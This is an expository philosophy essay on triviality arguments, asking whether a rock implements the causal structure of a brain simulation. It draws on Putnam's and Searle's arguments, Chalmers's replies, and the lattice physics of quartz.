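# Does a Rock Have the Causal Structure of a Brain Simulation?

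## The question and the terms it uses

In the philosophy of mind, a triviality argument is an argument that some ordinary object, usually a rock, a wall or a pail of water, carries out the same computations as a brain or a computer. Many people in cognitive science think that anything that runs the right computation has a mind. If a triviality argument works, they must either accept that things like rocks have minds or give up that view.

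A brain simulation is a process whose parts and transitions follow those of a brain at some chosen level of detail, such as neurons. A computer running one is physically a lump of silicon, metal and plastic in which one arrangement of charges gives way to another. A rock is also a lump of matter in which one arrangement gives way to another, since its atoms constantly vibrate and push on their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* remarks that a rock is no substitute for a computer, but it is surprisingly hard to say what the rock lacks. Kersten (2026), in a review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, counts smartphones, laptops and brains as computing systems and excludes buckets of water, rocks and solar systems, but grants that this distinction is harder to justify than one might expect.

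The question is whether a rock itself carries out the same computation as a brain simulation. A computer can simulate a rock, but that only makes the rock something a program describes.

### The argument and who rejects what

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Some computations are such that any system implementing them has a mind, and a brain simulation carries out one of these.
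2. A physical system implements a computation when their structures match, that is, when some rule pairs the system's states with the computation's states so that the changes of state line up.
3. For any computation, including the brain simulation's, there is a rule of that sort for a rock.
4. So a rock has a mind.

A physical system implements an abstract computation in the way that a laptop runs a program. Step 1 is the thesis of computational sufficiency. Chalmers (1996) says in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the ambitions of artificial intelligence rest on a claim of this kind. Most of the literature discusses minds or cognition, but the worry about rocks is often about conscious experience. Replacing "mind" with "experience" in steps 1 and 4 doesn't change the logic, but it changes which reasons for and against step 1 matter.

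The argument dates from the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss, according to Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, suggested that a bucket of water sitting in the sun implements the functional organisation of a human agent under a suitable grouping of its states. William Lycan, who first discussed "Hinckfuss's pail" in print in 1981, made the more cautious claim that so much goes on in the water that it might by chance briefly realise a human program. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that labels successive stretches of an object's history with the states of any chosen abstract machine. Two years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, told the American Philosophical Association that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the day. Chalmers replied to Putnam and Searle in 1996. The dispute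 continues on internet forums, where Mike Johnson has added the example of a bag of popcorn. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, by Euan McLean, treats such examples as evidence against the computational view, and David Manheim replied to him in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*.

Hardly any of these people want to accept that rocks have minds, but they disagree about which step to reject. Putnam rejected computational sufficiency. He concluded from his result that computational functionalism, roughly the view that the mind is the brain's software, cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. Searle had already rejected sufficiency for a different reason. He argued that a program consists of formal rules, and that formal rules alone never supply meaning.

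Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, also rejects computational sufficiency, though he supports the computational approach. He accepts that a bucket of water implements the computation a brain implements, but denies that this makes the bucket a mind. He points out that no other science has a comparable thesis. Biology, for instance, has no tidy condition for when a mass of cells and neurotransmitters counts as a brain. A bucket does not plan or use language, so there is nothing about it for a theory of cognition to explain. This seems right for cognition, which is evident in what a system can do. The argument is weaker for experience, because a completely paralysed person may do nothing and still feel a great deal.

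Chalmers keeps computational sufficiency but denies that the rock matches. He thinks step 2 is roughly right but too loose, and that once a match is properly defined, step 3 is false for any computation complicated enough to be a candidate for a mind. Most defenders of the computational view have also responded by restricting what counts as a match, in various ways. Manheim makes a related complaint, that whoever constructs the pairing has to run the computation somewhere else first, so the rock contributes nothing. John Norton had a similar hunch during a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. In his write-up, *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), he guesses that the pairing itself would need as rich a structure as a computer. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs every program, but he thinks his main point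 still holds, that nothing counts as a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one.

One can also accept all of the steps, but Chalmers notes that this implies an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere.

### States, transitions and traces

A light switch on a wall is enough to fix most of the vocabulary. It has two states, ON and OFF, and a transition is a change from one state to another. An abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them is a finite-state automaton, or FSA. Its states are undivided: ON is a bare label with nothing inside it. (A combinatorial-state automaton, whose state has several components that affect one another, comes closer to a brain.)

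If a small motor throws the lever once a second, the switch follows the rule ON → OFF, OFF → ON. Nothing outside the switch appears in this rule, so it describes an FSA without inputs, which has exactly one future from any starting state. If people operate the switch instead, its next state depends on both its present state and an input, so the rule needs a line for every combination of the two.

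| Present state | Input | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OFF | flick | ON |
| OFF | leave alone | OFF |
| ON | flick | OFF |
| ON | leave alone | ON |

This is an FSA with inputs, so a state can have more than one possible successor. It could also have outputs, such as a lit or unlit lamp.

A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through on one run. If a child flicks the hand-operated switch three times, once a second, its trace is OFF, ON, OFF, ON. The motorised switch has the same trace over the same three seconds. But the two are different machines, because the hand-operated switch would have stayed ON if the child had stopped after the first flick. A counterfactual transition is a change of state that would occur if the system were in a given state or received a given input, whether or not that ever happens. Two of the four lines in the table (the ones for "leave alone")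 describe transitions that don't occur in the child's run, but they are as much a part of the switch as the other two.

Chalmers puts great weight on this. He says a videotape of his life might pass through the right sequence of states but would still not be a cognitive system, because it could follow only that one sequence. It is much less clear whether the unused possibilities also matter to experience, and he acknowledges in a footnote that Tim Maudlin had argued in 1989 that they might not.

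A system's causal structure specifies which states of its parts cause which later states, including what would happen from states the system never enters. In the hand-operated switch, the lever's position and the push of a finger together cause the next position, and a push would still move the lever on days when nobody touches it. If two such switches are wired to one lamp on a staircase, the causal structure includes the lamp's dependence on both levers. A film of the staircase shows the lamp going on and off in the right order, but the lever in one frame has no effect on the lamp in the next.

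### Mappings and encodings

A real switch has infinitely many physical states because its lever angle and temperature can vary continuously, but the automaton has only two states. A mapping is a rule that assigns physical states to the states of an abstract computation. The natural mapping here assigns every lever angle above the horizontal to one of the automaton's states and every angle below it to the other.

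The electrician chooses which switch position means ON. It is usually up in American houses and down in British ones. An encoding is a mapping of this sort that specifies how a particular machine's physical states represent data. Searle borrows the philosopher Ned Block's example of a circuit in which 4 volts stands for 1 and 7 volts for 0, an assignment Block calls conventional. The table above fits both the American and the British encoding of the light switch, because swapping ON and OFF throughout gives the same four lines in a different order.

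That exchange of labels is an isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves every relevant relation. People often say that a computer, or a wall, is "isomorphic" to a program, but strictly speaking this is nearly always false. The mapping from lever angles to ON and OFF preserves the transitions, but it is many-to-one and discards everything else about the lever. Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. Grouping all the "up" angles into a single state first can restore an isomorphism, but the result then depends partly on the grouping, so it matters how freely one may group states. In a 2001 abstract quoted in *When Do Physical Systems Compute?*, Matthias Scheutz argued that implementation cannot rest on isomorphism. He proposed bisimulation instead, a looser relation that holds between two systems when each can match every step the other takes.

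A computer running a brain simulation has a lot of causal structure that no brain has, such as that of its cooling fan and leaking currents, and nobody expects a second computer running the same simulation to share it. The two computers share the causal structure that the many-to-one mapping preserves. So a rock would have the causal structure of a brain simulation if some mapping took the rock's states onto the simulation's states and preserved the causal relations among them, whatever else was going on in the rock.

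### The simple mapping account

The most permissive theory of implementation is the simple mapping account, a name due to Peter Godfrey-Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to papers that Putnam wrote in the 1960s, which means that Putnam's later argument was aimed at a view he had helped to create. A physical system P performs a computation C, on this account, if there is a mapping *f* from states of P to states of C that meets one condition:

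> Whenever P is in a state p₁ with *f*(p₁) = s₁, and C has the transition s₁ → s₂, P goes into a state p₂ with *f*(p₂) = s₂.

On this account, the physical transitions mirror the formal ones. The account is attractive partly because, as *Computation in Context* (2024) notes, it relies only on the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and covers a wide range of computational models. The account also explains why a brass switch and a plastic one can implement the same automaton, and Schweizer likes it because it adds no assumptions to the mathematics of computation.

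The simple mapping account excludes very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the morning sun that warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to OFF, and T+1 and T+3 to ON, the rock goes OFF, ON, OFF, ON, so by this account it implements the motorised light switch. The rock meets the condition above because that condition concerns only what the rock actually does that morning. In the evening, the same rock at temperature T might well cool down. Even in the morning, the sun causes the warming, so being at T does not cause the rock to reach T+1. A theory that required the rock's counterfactual transitions, or its causal relations, to match those of the switch would rule this mapping out.

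### Three claims about rocks and computers

Some of the confusion comes from conflating claims of very different strength. The weakest is that every physical system has some causal structure. This is hard to deny, and if computation is just causal structure described abstractly, it follows that everything computes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that conclusion limited pancomputationalism. Chalmers readily accepts it, because the computation can be trivial. Every system implements an automaton with a single state, and most implement one with two. This does make a rock a computer in the same sense as a laptop, as critics complain, but the two perform very different computations, and nothing about minds follows from a one-state automaton.

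A stronger claim is that every rock matches some possible computer. One starts with the rock and can imagine any machine, with any encoding, whose states would track the rock's. An even stronger claim is that every rock matches a brain simulation, where the computation is fixed beforehand and the rock has to fit it. This does not follow from the previous claim, because the computer that matches a given rock need not be one that simulates a brain.

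Searle states that every object is a digital computer under some description, and that for every program there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it. Neither principle implies that a given rock implements a given program. He also asserts that a big enough wall implements every program, including any that a brain implements. Schweizer notes that Searle offers no further defence of this claim, but adds that Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. That proof, like Putnam's, uses the simple mapping account. The argument for rock minds needs the strongest of the three claims, the one about a brain simulation fixed in advance. Whether that claim holds under a stricter account of matching depends first on how the atoms in a rock affect one another.

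## What causal structure a rock has

Quartz is a good rock to start with because it is common and physicists have studied it closely. It has two oxygen atoms for every silicon atom, and a kilogram contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. *Lattice thermal conductivities of two SiO2 polymorphs by first-principles calculation* (Mizokami, Togo and Tanaka, 2018) describes a crystal in which each silicon atom sits at the centre of a tetrahedron with an oxygen atom at each corner. Neighbouring tetrahedra share corners, and a pattern of nine atoms repeats throughout the crystal. In the paper's calculations, the crystal vibrates at frequencies up to about 25 terahertz, with two narrow bands above 30. A terahertz is 10¹² cycles per second, so a typical vibration repeats about 10¹³ times a second.

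### The forces between atoms

Every atom in a crystal has a resting position, where the forces from all the other atoms cancel out. To describe the vibrations, physicists write the crystal's potential energy V in terms of how far the atoms have moved from rest. Each atom can move in three directions, so it contributes three displacements, and u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on run through all the displacements of all the atoms. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) use in *First-principles phonon physics using the Pheasy code* is:

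> V = V₀ + Σ Aᵢuᵢ + ½ Σ Bᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + ⅙ Σ Cᵢⱼₖuᵢuⱼuₖ + …

V₀ is the energy when every atom is at rest, and it doesn't affect the motion because it is constant. The A terms represent the force on an atom at its resting position. They are all zero because the forces balance there by definition.

The B terms describe springs. If i and j belong to the same atom, Bᵢⱼ gives how strongly that atom is pulled back towards rest. If they belong to different atoms, it gives how strongly moving one atom pushes or pulls the other. The force along direction i is −Σ Bᵢⱼuⱼ, so doubling the displacements doubles the force. Physicists call a model that stops at the B terms harmonic. The C terms and all later terms are anharmonic, and they correct for the ways real chemical bonds differ from perfect springs. For example, a bond usually resists squeezing more than stretching. Adding the kinetic energy, ½mv² for each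 atom, gives the total energy, from which the laws of motion follow. The exact laws are quantum, but the classical picture correctly shows which atoms act on which.

Most of the B and C numbers are close to zero. Lin and colleagues note that they shrink rapidly, especially the anharmonic ones, as the distance between the atoms increases. The largest anharmonic forces act between atoms that share a chemical bond, according to *Compressive sensing lattice dynamics. I. General formalism* (2018). Electrical forces reach further, and Mizokami and colleagues had to include them to get sensible results for quartz. Even so, an atom's next movement depends mainly on a few close neighbours.

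### Pushing one atom

One way to find out what causes what in a system is to change one part and see what happens to the others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Nature of Radiation-Induced Defects in Quartz*, using a computer simulation of radiation damage. They took a block of at least several thousand atoms at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and gave one randomly chosen atom 300, 600 or 900 electronvolts of energy. An atom's ordinary heat motion at that temperature amounts to a few hundredths of an electronvolt. The atom hit its neighbours, and these hit theirs. Most of the collisions were over within one to three picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The temperature then returned to 300 kelvin because a simulated thermostat on the surrounding atoms removed the heat, as the rest of a large rock would.

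A gentle push dislodges nothing, but the displaced atom pulls on the atoms bonded to it, they pull on theirs, and a wave spreads through the crystal. The anharmonic forces gradually break the wave up into many small vibrations in all directions, which leaves the rock very slightly warmer.

The neighbouring atoms would have moved differently without the push, or if the push had been in another direction. Wang and colleagues also calculated the energy needed to knock an atom permanently out of place. Averaged over directions, it was 28.9 electronvolts for oxygen and 70.5 for silicon, which has four bonds to break rather than two. Hardly any atom in a rock will ever be hit that hard, but the figures describe what would happen if one were. The rock's causal structure therefore includes counterfactual transitions. Chalmers requires the links between states to be lawful, which means they must hold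 in all circumstances, as gravity does. The forces between the atoms in a rock easily meet this requirement.

The same goes for a bucket of water or a wall. Every physical system has some causal structure, however simple, even if its parts do not interact. For example, two pebbles on different continents could be counted as a single object. Each pebble has its own causal structure, and the pair has one too, in which moving one pebble leaves the other where it is.

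According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a post on the Brains Blog, many theories of physical computation also imply that every system performs some computation. This does little to undermine the computational view of the mind. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) argues that a stomach implements some computation, but his desktop computer could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. The computational view holds that computation is enough to produce a mind, but only if it is of a particular kind that most objects may well not perform.

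### The same crystal in other variables

So far the parts of the rock have been its atoms, but one can divide up the same motion differently. Suppose there are just two atoms, each of mass m, that can move only left and right. A spring of stiffness k ties each atom to a wall, and a spring of stiffness c ties them to each other. If x and y are their displacements, the equations of motion are:

> m × acceleration of x = −kx − c(x − y)
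>
> m × acceleration of y = −ky − c(y − x)

Each equation contains both x and y, so each atom's motion depends on the other's. Now let s = x + y and d = x − y. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives:

> m × acceleration of s = −ks
>
> m × acceleration of d = −(k + 2c)d

The first equation contains only s and the second only d, so the sum and difference oscillate independently, each at its own frequency, even though the atoms influence each other.

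The same change of variables works for a whole crystal. It replaces the atoms' displacements with the amplitudes of the crystal's normal modes, which are patterns of vibration in which every atom moves at the same frequency. There are as many modes as displacements, about 9 × 10²⁵ for a kilogram of quartz. No information is lost, because the mode amplitudes fix the position of every atom, as *Wave theory of lattice dynamics* (2024) points out. If Q is the amplitude of a mode and ω is 2π times its frequency, the harmonic part of the potential energy is ½ Σ ω²Q², as in *Breakdown of phonon band theory in MgO* (2023). No term contains two different modes, so in these variables an ideal harmonic crystal is a collection of oscillators that do not affect one another.

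If the crystal's parts are taken to be atoms, a push on one atom disturbs one part, and the disturbance spreads to the others. If the parts are taken to be modes, the same push sets a vast number of oscillators going at once, and nothing spreads, because each oscillator continues on its own. Disturbing a single mode would require moving atoms throughout the crystal at the same moment and in exactly the right proportions. Both descriptions are correct and give the same predictions, so it makes little sense to ask whether the parts of a crystal affect one another without saying what the parts are.

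Anharmonic forces make the modes interact. If the springs to the walls in the two-atom example are imperfect and add gx³ + gy³ to the energy, for some constant g, then the energy in the new variables includes a term proportional to sd². The oscillation of d therefore pushes on s. In quartz, the main anharmonic effect involves three modes at a time. One vibration splits into two, or two merge into one, conserving energy. As a result, vibrations that would last forever in a harmonic crystal die away. *Thermodynamics of anharmonic lattices from first-principles* (2019) describes the harmonic model as accurate when temperatures are low enough and atoms heavy enough for displacements to stay small. Treating the modes of a real rock as independent is thus an approximation, though often a good one.

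Whether the modes interact matters for computation. In a harmonic crystal, the response to two pushes is the sum of the responses to each push alone. Suppose pushes on two atoms stand for two inputs, and the later displacement of a third atom stands for the output. An AND gate, a basic component of processors, gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1. A sum cannot behave like that, because if neither push has an effect by itself, both together have none. Counting one unit of displacement as 0 and two units as 1 would give an AND, but the person reading the crystal would be supplying the threshold, and nothing in the crystal would convert the two units back to one for the next step. Anharmonic forces make the combined response differ from the sum, so a real rock has the kind of interaction a gate needs, though the effect is weak when the displacements are small.

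### How a rock differs from a processor or a brain

Processors and brains also consist of atoms that push on one another, but they differ from a rock in how those atoms are arranged. A memory cell in a processor, for instance, has two states that are easy to tell apart, and it stays in one until the circuit changes it. Vibrations in a rock are much less stable. A few picoseconds after a blow, its energy has spread so widely that no practical measurement could show which atom received it. The exact positions of the atoms still depend on the blow, but in a very complicated way.

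Rocks have some lasting states. A scratch can remain for centuries, and Chalmers gives marks on rocks as an example of something that stays in whatever state one puts it in. Rocks can also have marks on the scale of atoms. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results implies that a blow of 300 electronvolts leaves about nine defects, meaning atoms with too many or too few bonds. Where an oxygen atom is missing, the gap can trap an electron and alter the optical properties of the quartz, and researchers use this to estimate how much radiation damage a sample has suffered. In this sense a rock stores information, but a scratch only slightly alters the vibrations around it, whereas a stored bit in a computer can determine which instruction runs next.

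The 28.9 electronvolts needed to dislodge an oxygen atom is a threshold, and neurons have thresholds too. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse if the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, and otherwise sends nothing. The neuron powers the pulse from its own energy supply, so the pulse is as strong at the far end as at the start and can help set off the next cell. A processor's transistors also draw on a power supply to keep their signals strong. In quartz, by contrast, each collision divides up the energy of the original blow, and soon no atom has enough to dislodge another.

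The connections in quartz also differ from those in a brain. A neuron's output fibre can run past thousands of nearby cells to reach a specific distant one. The long-range electrical forces in quartz weaken smoothly with distance and act on everything within reach. An ideal crystal also has the same connections in every repeating unit, and Lin and colleagues explain that such symmetries greatly reduce the number of independent force constants. A short list of numbers can therefore describe the forces in a kilogram of perfect quartz, while a brain's wiring has no comparable repetition.

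This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a system with uniform, short-range connections can still compute something complicated if its rule and starting pattern are suitable. In the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, every cell of a grid follows the same simple rule, which depends only on nearby cells, yet the system can carry out any computation if it starts from the right pattern. But there is no reason to expect the random heat motion of a rock to provide a suitable pattern.

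It also matters that a processor follows the same rule every time. It adds 2 and 3 correctly whatever its individual electrons are doing. A rock is just as dependable at the level of atoms, because the forces obey the same laws everywhere and at all times. But dependable laws for atoms do not guarantee dependable rules for larger or vaguer states. Wang and colleagues simulated each blow 100 times, striking a randomly chosen atom each time, and fewer than 7% of the struck oxygen atoms left a lasting gap. "An oxygen atom receives a hard blow" is therefore a poor guide to whether a gap will form, because the outcome depends on details this description omits.

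Some of a rock's vibrations are much more regular. The quartz in a watch typically vibrates 32,768 times a second, and the watch keeps time by counting these vibrations. A loose pebble also rings at definite frequencies when someone taps it, but it soon stops because no battery replaces the energy it loses.

Rocks thus have lasting states, thresholds and regular rhythms, but these do not work together as they do in a computer. *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?*, a blog post drafted in 2017, reports that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, when asked about the distinction, called it meaningless, "like the difference between alive and not-alive." Biologists can describe many differences between living and dead things, and we can likewise describe many differences between computers and rocks, though Lamport may be right that there is no sharp boundary.

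None of this proves that a rock lacks the causal structure of a brain simulation. An obvious physical resemblance to a brain is not necessary, since a laptop running such a simulation has none. The laptop may store a neuron's voltage as a number spread over several dozen memory cells, far from the cells that represent neighbouring neurons. Chalmers concedes that until physicists know what matter is ultimately made of, nobody can prove that ordinary objects do not implement every computation, because every proton might have an infinitely rich inner structure. He adds that anyone who thinks ordinary objects do implement every computation would need a remarkably strong argument.

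The normal modes also show how much a rock's causal structure can depend on the choice of variables. The same rock can be described as a web of interacting atoms or as a set of independent oscillators. Someone who believes that the rock matches a brain simulation can therefore accept everything above about atoms and propose stranger variables. Unless there is a good reason to forbid it, one of these might group together states of the whole rock that have nothing in common except the times at which they occur.

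## Matching a rock to a computation by labelling its states

Putnam's proof relies on groupings of this kind. *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) quotes his theorem: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the theorem covers rocks, walls and almost everything else. "Realization" means implementation, and the automata are FSAs. Putnam starts with FSAs that have no inputs.

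### Putnam's proof

The proof is about the rock's total state, which is everything physical about the rock at one instant, including the position and velocity of every atom. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, explains the proof by picturing each possible total state as a point in a space that physicists call phase space. For a kilogram of quartz, this space has about 1.8 × 10²⁶ dimensions, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. As the atoms move, the point that represents the rock's state traces a path through the space.

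Putnam assumes that the path never returns to a point it has already visited, which he calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He argues that no ordinary object is ever in quite the same state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every one of them. Chalmers isn't sure that the principle always holds, because influences from several sources could cancel out. He accepts it anyway, since a theorem about every non-repeating system would still be a strong result.

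The rest is bookkeeping:

1. Choose an automaton. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them, so a run of seven steps from A is ABABABA.
2. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven one-minute intervals.
3. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. An instant on the border, such as 12:01 exactly, belongs to the later minute.
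4. Combine s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ into one large set, a, and combine s₂, s₄ and s₆ into another, b.
5. Map a to A and b to B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock is in a, then b, then a again, which matches the automaton's sequence of states. Step 3 relies on the assumption that the rock does not repeat a total state. If the rock were in the same total state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both a and b, and the mapping would have to give it two labels.

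The same method works for any FSA without inputs, however complex. One writes down the FSA's run, divides the period into as many intervals as the run has steps, and labels each interval with the FSA's state at the corresponding step. Intervals with the same label form one set. A run of a billion steps only needs shorter intervals or a longer period.

Chalmers thinks some critics misread this proof when they complain that the rock's states change their meaning over time. The phrase "everyone who was in this room on Tuesday" uses a time to pick out a group of people, but they are still the same people on Wednesday. Likewise, the rock's state a is a fixed set of total states, and the times only pick out its members. Chalmers also declines to dismiss such sets as unnatural, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule them out.

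### A simulated neuron in a rock

The same recipe works for something more like a piece of a brain. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes the standard simplified neuron, which multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a simulated neuron also keeps its charge from one step to the next, and that a constant current adds one unit per step. On reaching three units it fires, which empties it. Its states are 0, 1, 2 and F, for "firing". There is also a state D, for "depleted", in which the charge is one unit below empty. The neuron never gets into D by itself, but a programmer can start it there. The complete rule is:

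> D → 0, 0 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → F, F → 0

If the neuron starts at 0 and runs for seven steps, the labelling looks like this:

| Minute starting at | Rock's total states | Neuron's state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s₁ | 0 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | 1 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | 2 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | F |
| 12:04 | s₅ | 0 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | 1 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | 2 |

The physical state for 0 is therefore "s₁ or s₅", for 1 it is "s₂ or s₆", for 2 it is "s₃ or s₇", and for F it is s₄ alone. On the simple mapping account, the rock has simulated a neuron that charged up, fired and began charging again.

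Matching a rock to a whole brain simulation would be no harder in principle. We would treat the entire contents of the computer's memory at each step as a single state, give each state its own name, and write these names in the right-hand column. *Computation in Context* reports that philosophers widely regard the simple mapping account as untenable, and this kind of result helps to explain why.

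Only the right-hand column contains anything about neurons, and we have to work out the neuron's run before we can fill it in. The rock's column would be the same for a neuron that fired every second step, or for a program that played chess. But this doesn't yet refute Putnam, because the simple mapping account requires only that a suitable mapping exists, no matter how anyone finds it.

### Searle's wall

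Searle made the same claim about the wall in his 1990 lecture and his 1992 book, but he strengthened the general principle behind it. In the lecture, he claimed only that for every program, there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it. In the book, which White quotes in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, he claimed that any sufficiently complex object implements any program. Unlike the earlier principle, this one applies to any particular wall or rock that is complex enough.

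Searle says that a wall runs WordStar because some pattern of its molecule movements has the same structure as the program. Sprevak explains the reasoning. A computer running a word processor undergoes electrical, thermal, vibrational and gravitational changes, and it runs the program because the pattern of electrical changes has the right structure. A typical brick wall has more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern in their movements almost certainly has that structure too. Sprevak adds that a sceptic can reasonably ask Searle to produce the pattern. A large number of movements doesn't guarantee a match with a particular program, just as a large number of pebbles on a beach doesn't guarantee that some of them spell out a particular sentence. Putnam's proof avoids this problem because it includes a method for finding the pattern, and it also works for small, simple objects.

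Jack Copeland's 1996 proof gives a method for matching the wall's states to a run of WordStar. As Scheutz describes it in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, one first chooses parts of the wall to act as registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. One then runs WordStar on a real computer and records the contents of every register at each step. Finally, one pairs the contents at each step with whatever states the chosen parts of the wall were in during a corresponding interval. According to Shagrir, a register may occupy different parts of the wall at different times.

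Copeland didn't believe that the wall was running WordStar. He objected that all the computing had taken place in the other machine, and that the labels covered only the period of the recording, not what would have happened if the typist had pressed a different key. He proposed that a genuine match must not depend on labels chosen after the fact and must get such counterfactuals right.

Searle comes close to agreeing. In his 1990 lecture, he mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, which suggests that a more realistic definition of computation would emphasise causal relations among the program's states and people's ability to program and control the machine. In the book, as White quotes it, he adds that the causal structure must be sufficient to support counterfactuals. He leaves it to Chalmers to work out how such requirements would stop the wall from running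 every program. Chalmers mainly addresses Putnam's proof, but concludes that Searle's wall example almost certainly fails too.

### Disturbances and unused states

The statement that a rock in state a goes into state b could be a summary of what happened between 12:00 and 12:07, in which case Putnam's labelling makes it true. Or it could mean that the rock would go into b however it had come to be in a. Chalmers calls the second kind of statement a strong conditional and argues that implementing a computation requires it. For example, a light switch that went from OFF to ON three times, each time because of a different accident, would not be a working switch.

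Putnam's rock fails this test. The labelled states lie along a single path through a space of 10²⁶ dimensions. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03 and shaken the ground, the rock's atoms would have moved slightly differently, and from then on the rock would have been in total states that never actually occurred. Those states have no labels, so the proof doesn't show that the rock would still have gone from a to b. Chalmers points out that Putnam can hardly dismiss such disturbances, because Putnam's proof relies on outside influences to ensure that the rock never repeats a total state.

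Putnam tries to show that state a causes state b. He imagines a being that knows all of mathematics and the laws of nature. If it knows that the rock is in a, and knows the conditions at the rock's surface at that moment, it can work out the rock's exact total state. It can then calculate what happens next, provided that it also knows the surface conditions during the following minutes. Chalmers objects to this last requirement. The state in one minute is supposed to bring about the state in the next, but here the outcome also depends on what reaches the rock later, such as light and vibration, so the same starting state could lead to different next states.

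The labelling also leaves out the neuron's state D. D doesn't occur in the run from 12:00 to 12:07, so nothing in the rock corresponds to it or to the transition D → 0. One could label some states that the rock never enters as D, but there is no reason to think they would lead to a state labelled 0. As a summary of the run, "whenever the rock is in D, it next goes into 0" would still be true, but only because the rock is never in D. Most useful programs leave many states unused on any one run. A word processor used to write one letter, for example, never enters the states it would need for other letters.

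The labelling captures a trace, the sequence of states in a single run. Any system that implements the neuron and starts at 0 must go through 0, 1, 2, F, 0, 1, 2, but a system can go through that sequence without implementing the neuron. Chalmers, who credits this observation to Joseph O'Rourke, therefore tightens the definition of implementation. He requires every formal state to have a physical counterpart, and every transition in the automaton's rule to correspond to a strong conditional that is true of the physical system.

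Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals. On David Lewis's theory of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a. Deciding whether that is true requires considering possible situations that are similar to the actual one except that a is missing. Putnam replied that "similar" and "possible situation" are vaguer than the notion of implementation they are supposed to clarify. This may be a fair criticism of Lewis, but Chalmers doesn't need similarity. He asks whether a leads to b in all or nearly all situations that contain a, whether or not they resemble the actual one. Engineers can test a chip this way by starting it in many different states, without ranking those states by how close they are to ordinary use.

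Someone might still think a trace is enough for experience, since the unused transitions never happen. *Dancing with pixies* discusses Putnam's argument and the criticism of it, and also gives up the claim that every open system implements every FSA, defending a weaker result instead.

### A clock and a dial

The objections so far are that a rock's states are too easily disturbed to match a brain simulation and that too few of them have labels. These objections are not enough, because Chalmers shows that one can repair Putnam's argument on both points by assuming only that the rock contains a clock and a dial.

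A clock here is any part of the rock that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might provide one. Many rocks contain traces of uranium, for instance, and the number of uranium atoms that have decayed can only go up. Each decay happens at a random time, but this doesn't matter because an automaton's rule specifies only the order of its states. A dial is any part, such as a scratch, that can be in many different states and stays in whichever one somebody puts it in.

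Let [i, j] stand for every total state of the rock in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. If the rock is in [1, j], it will go on to [2, j], [3, j] and so on, because the clock advances and the dial stays put. The following procedure then gives a mapping for any FSA without inputs:

1. Suppose that the dial is actually at 1. Give [1, 1] the label of the automaton's starting state, and label [2, 1], [3, 1] and the rest by following the automaton's rule.
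2. If some formal state has not come up, give its label to [1, 2], and label [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on by following the rule from there.
3. If another formal state is still missing, start again at [1, 3]. Continue until none is left, which must happen eventually because an FSA has finitely many states.
4. For each formal state, combine all the physical states that have its label into one set.

For the neuron, two positions of the dial are enough:

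| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 | Clock at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | F | 0 | 1 |
| Dial at 2 | D | 0 | 1 | 2 | F | 0 |

The neuron's rule includes the transition 2 → F. The label 2 appears at [3, 1] and [4, 2], and in both places the clock's next tick takes the rock to a state labelled F. The same holds for every other label, because the procedure fills each row by following the rule. The unused state D is no longer a problem. If somebody had set the dial to 2 at the start, the rock would have gone through D, 0, 1, 2, so the counterfactual transition D → 0 has a physical counterpart.

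Disturbances no longer matter either. In Putnam's version, the state for the third minute contained only the total states the rock actually went through in that minute. Here, [3, 1] contains every total state in which the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 1, whatever the rest of the rock is doing. A passing lorry moves the atoms but doesn't change the count of decayed uranium or remove the scratch.

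The states in the last column have no successors. Chalmers addresses this problem by supposing that the clock never stops, and he thinks most continuous systems probably contain such a clock. The uranium clock would run out, but only after billions of years.

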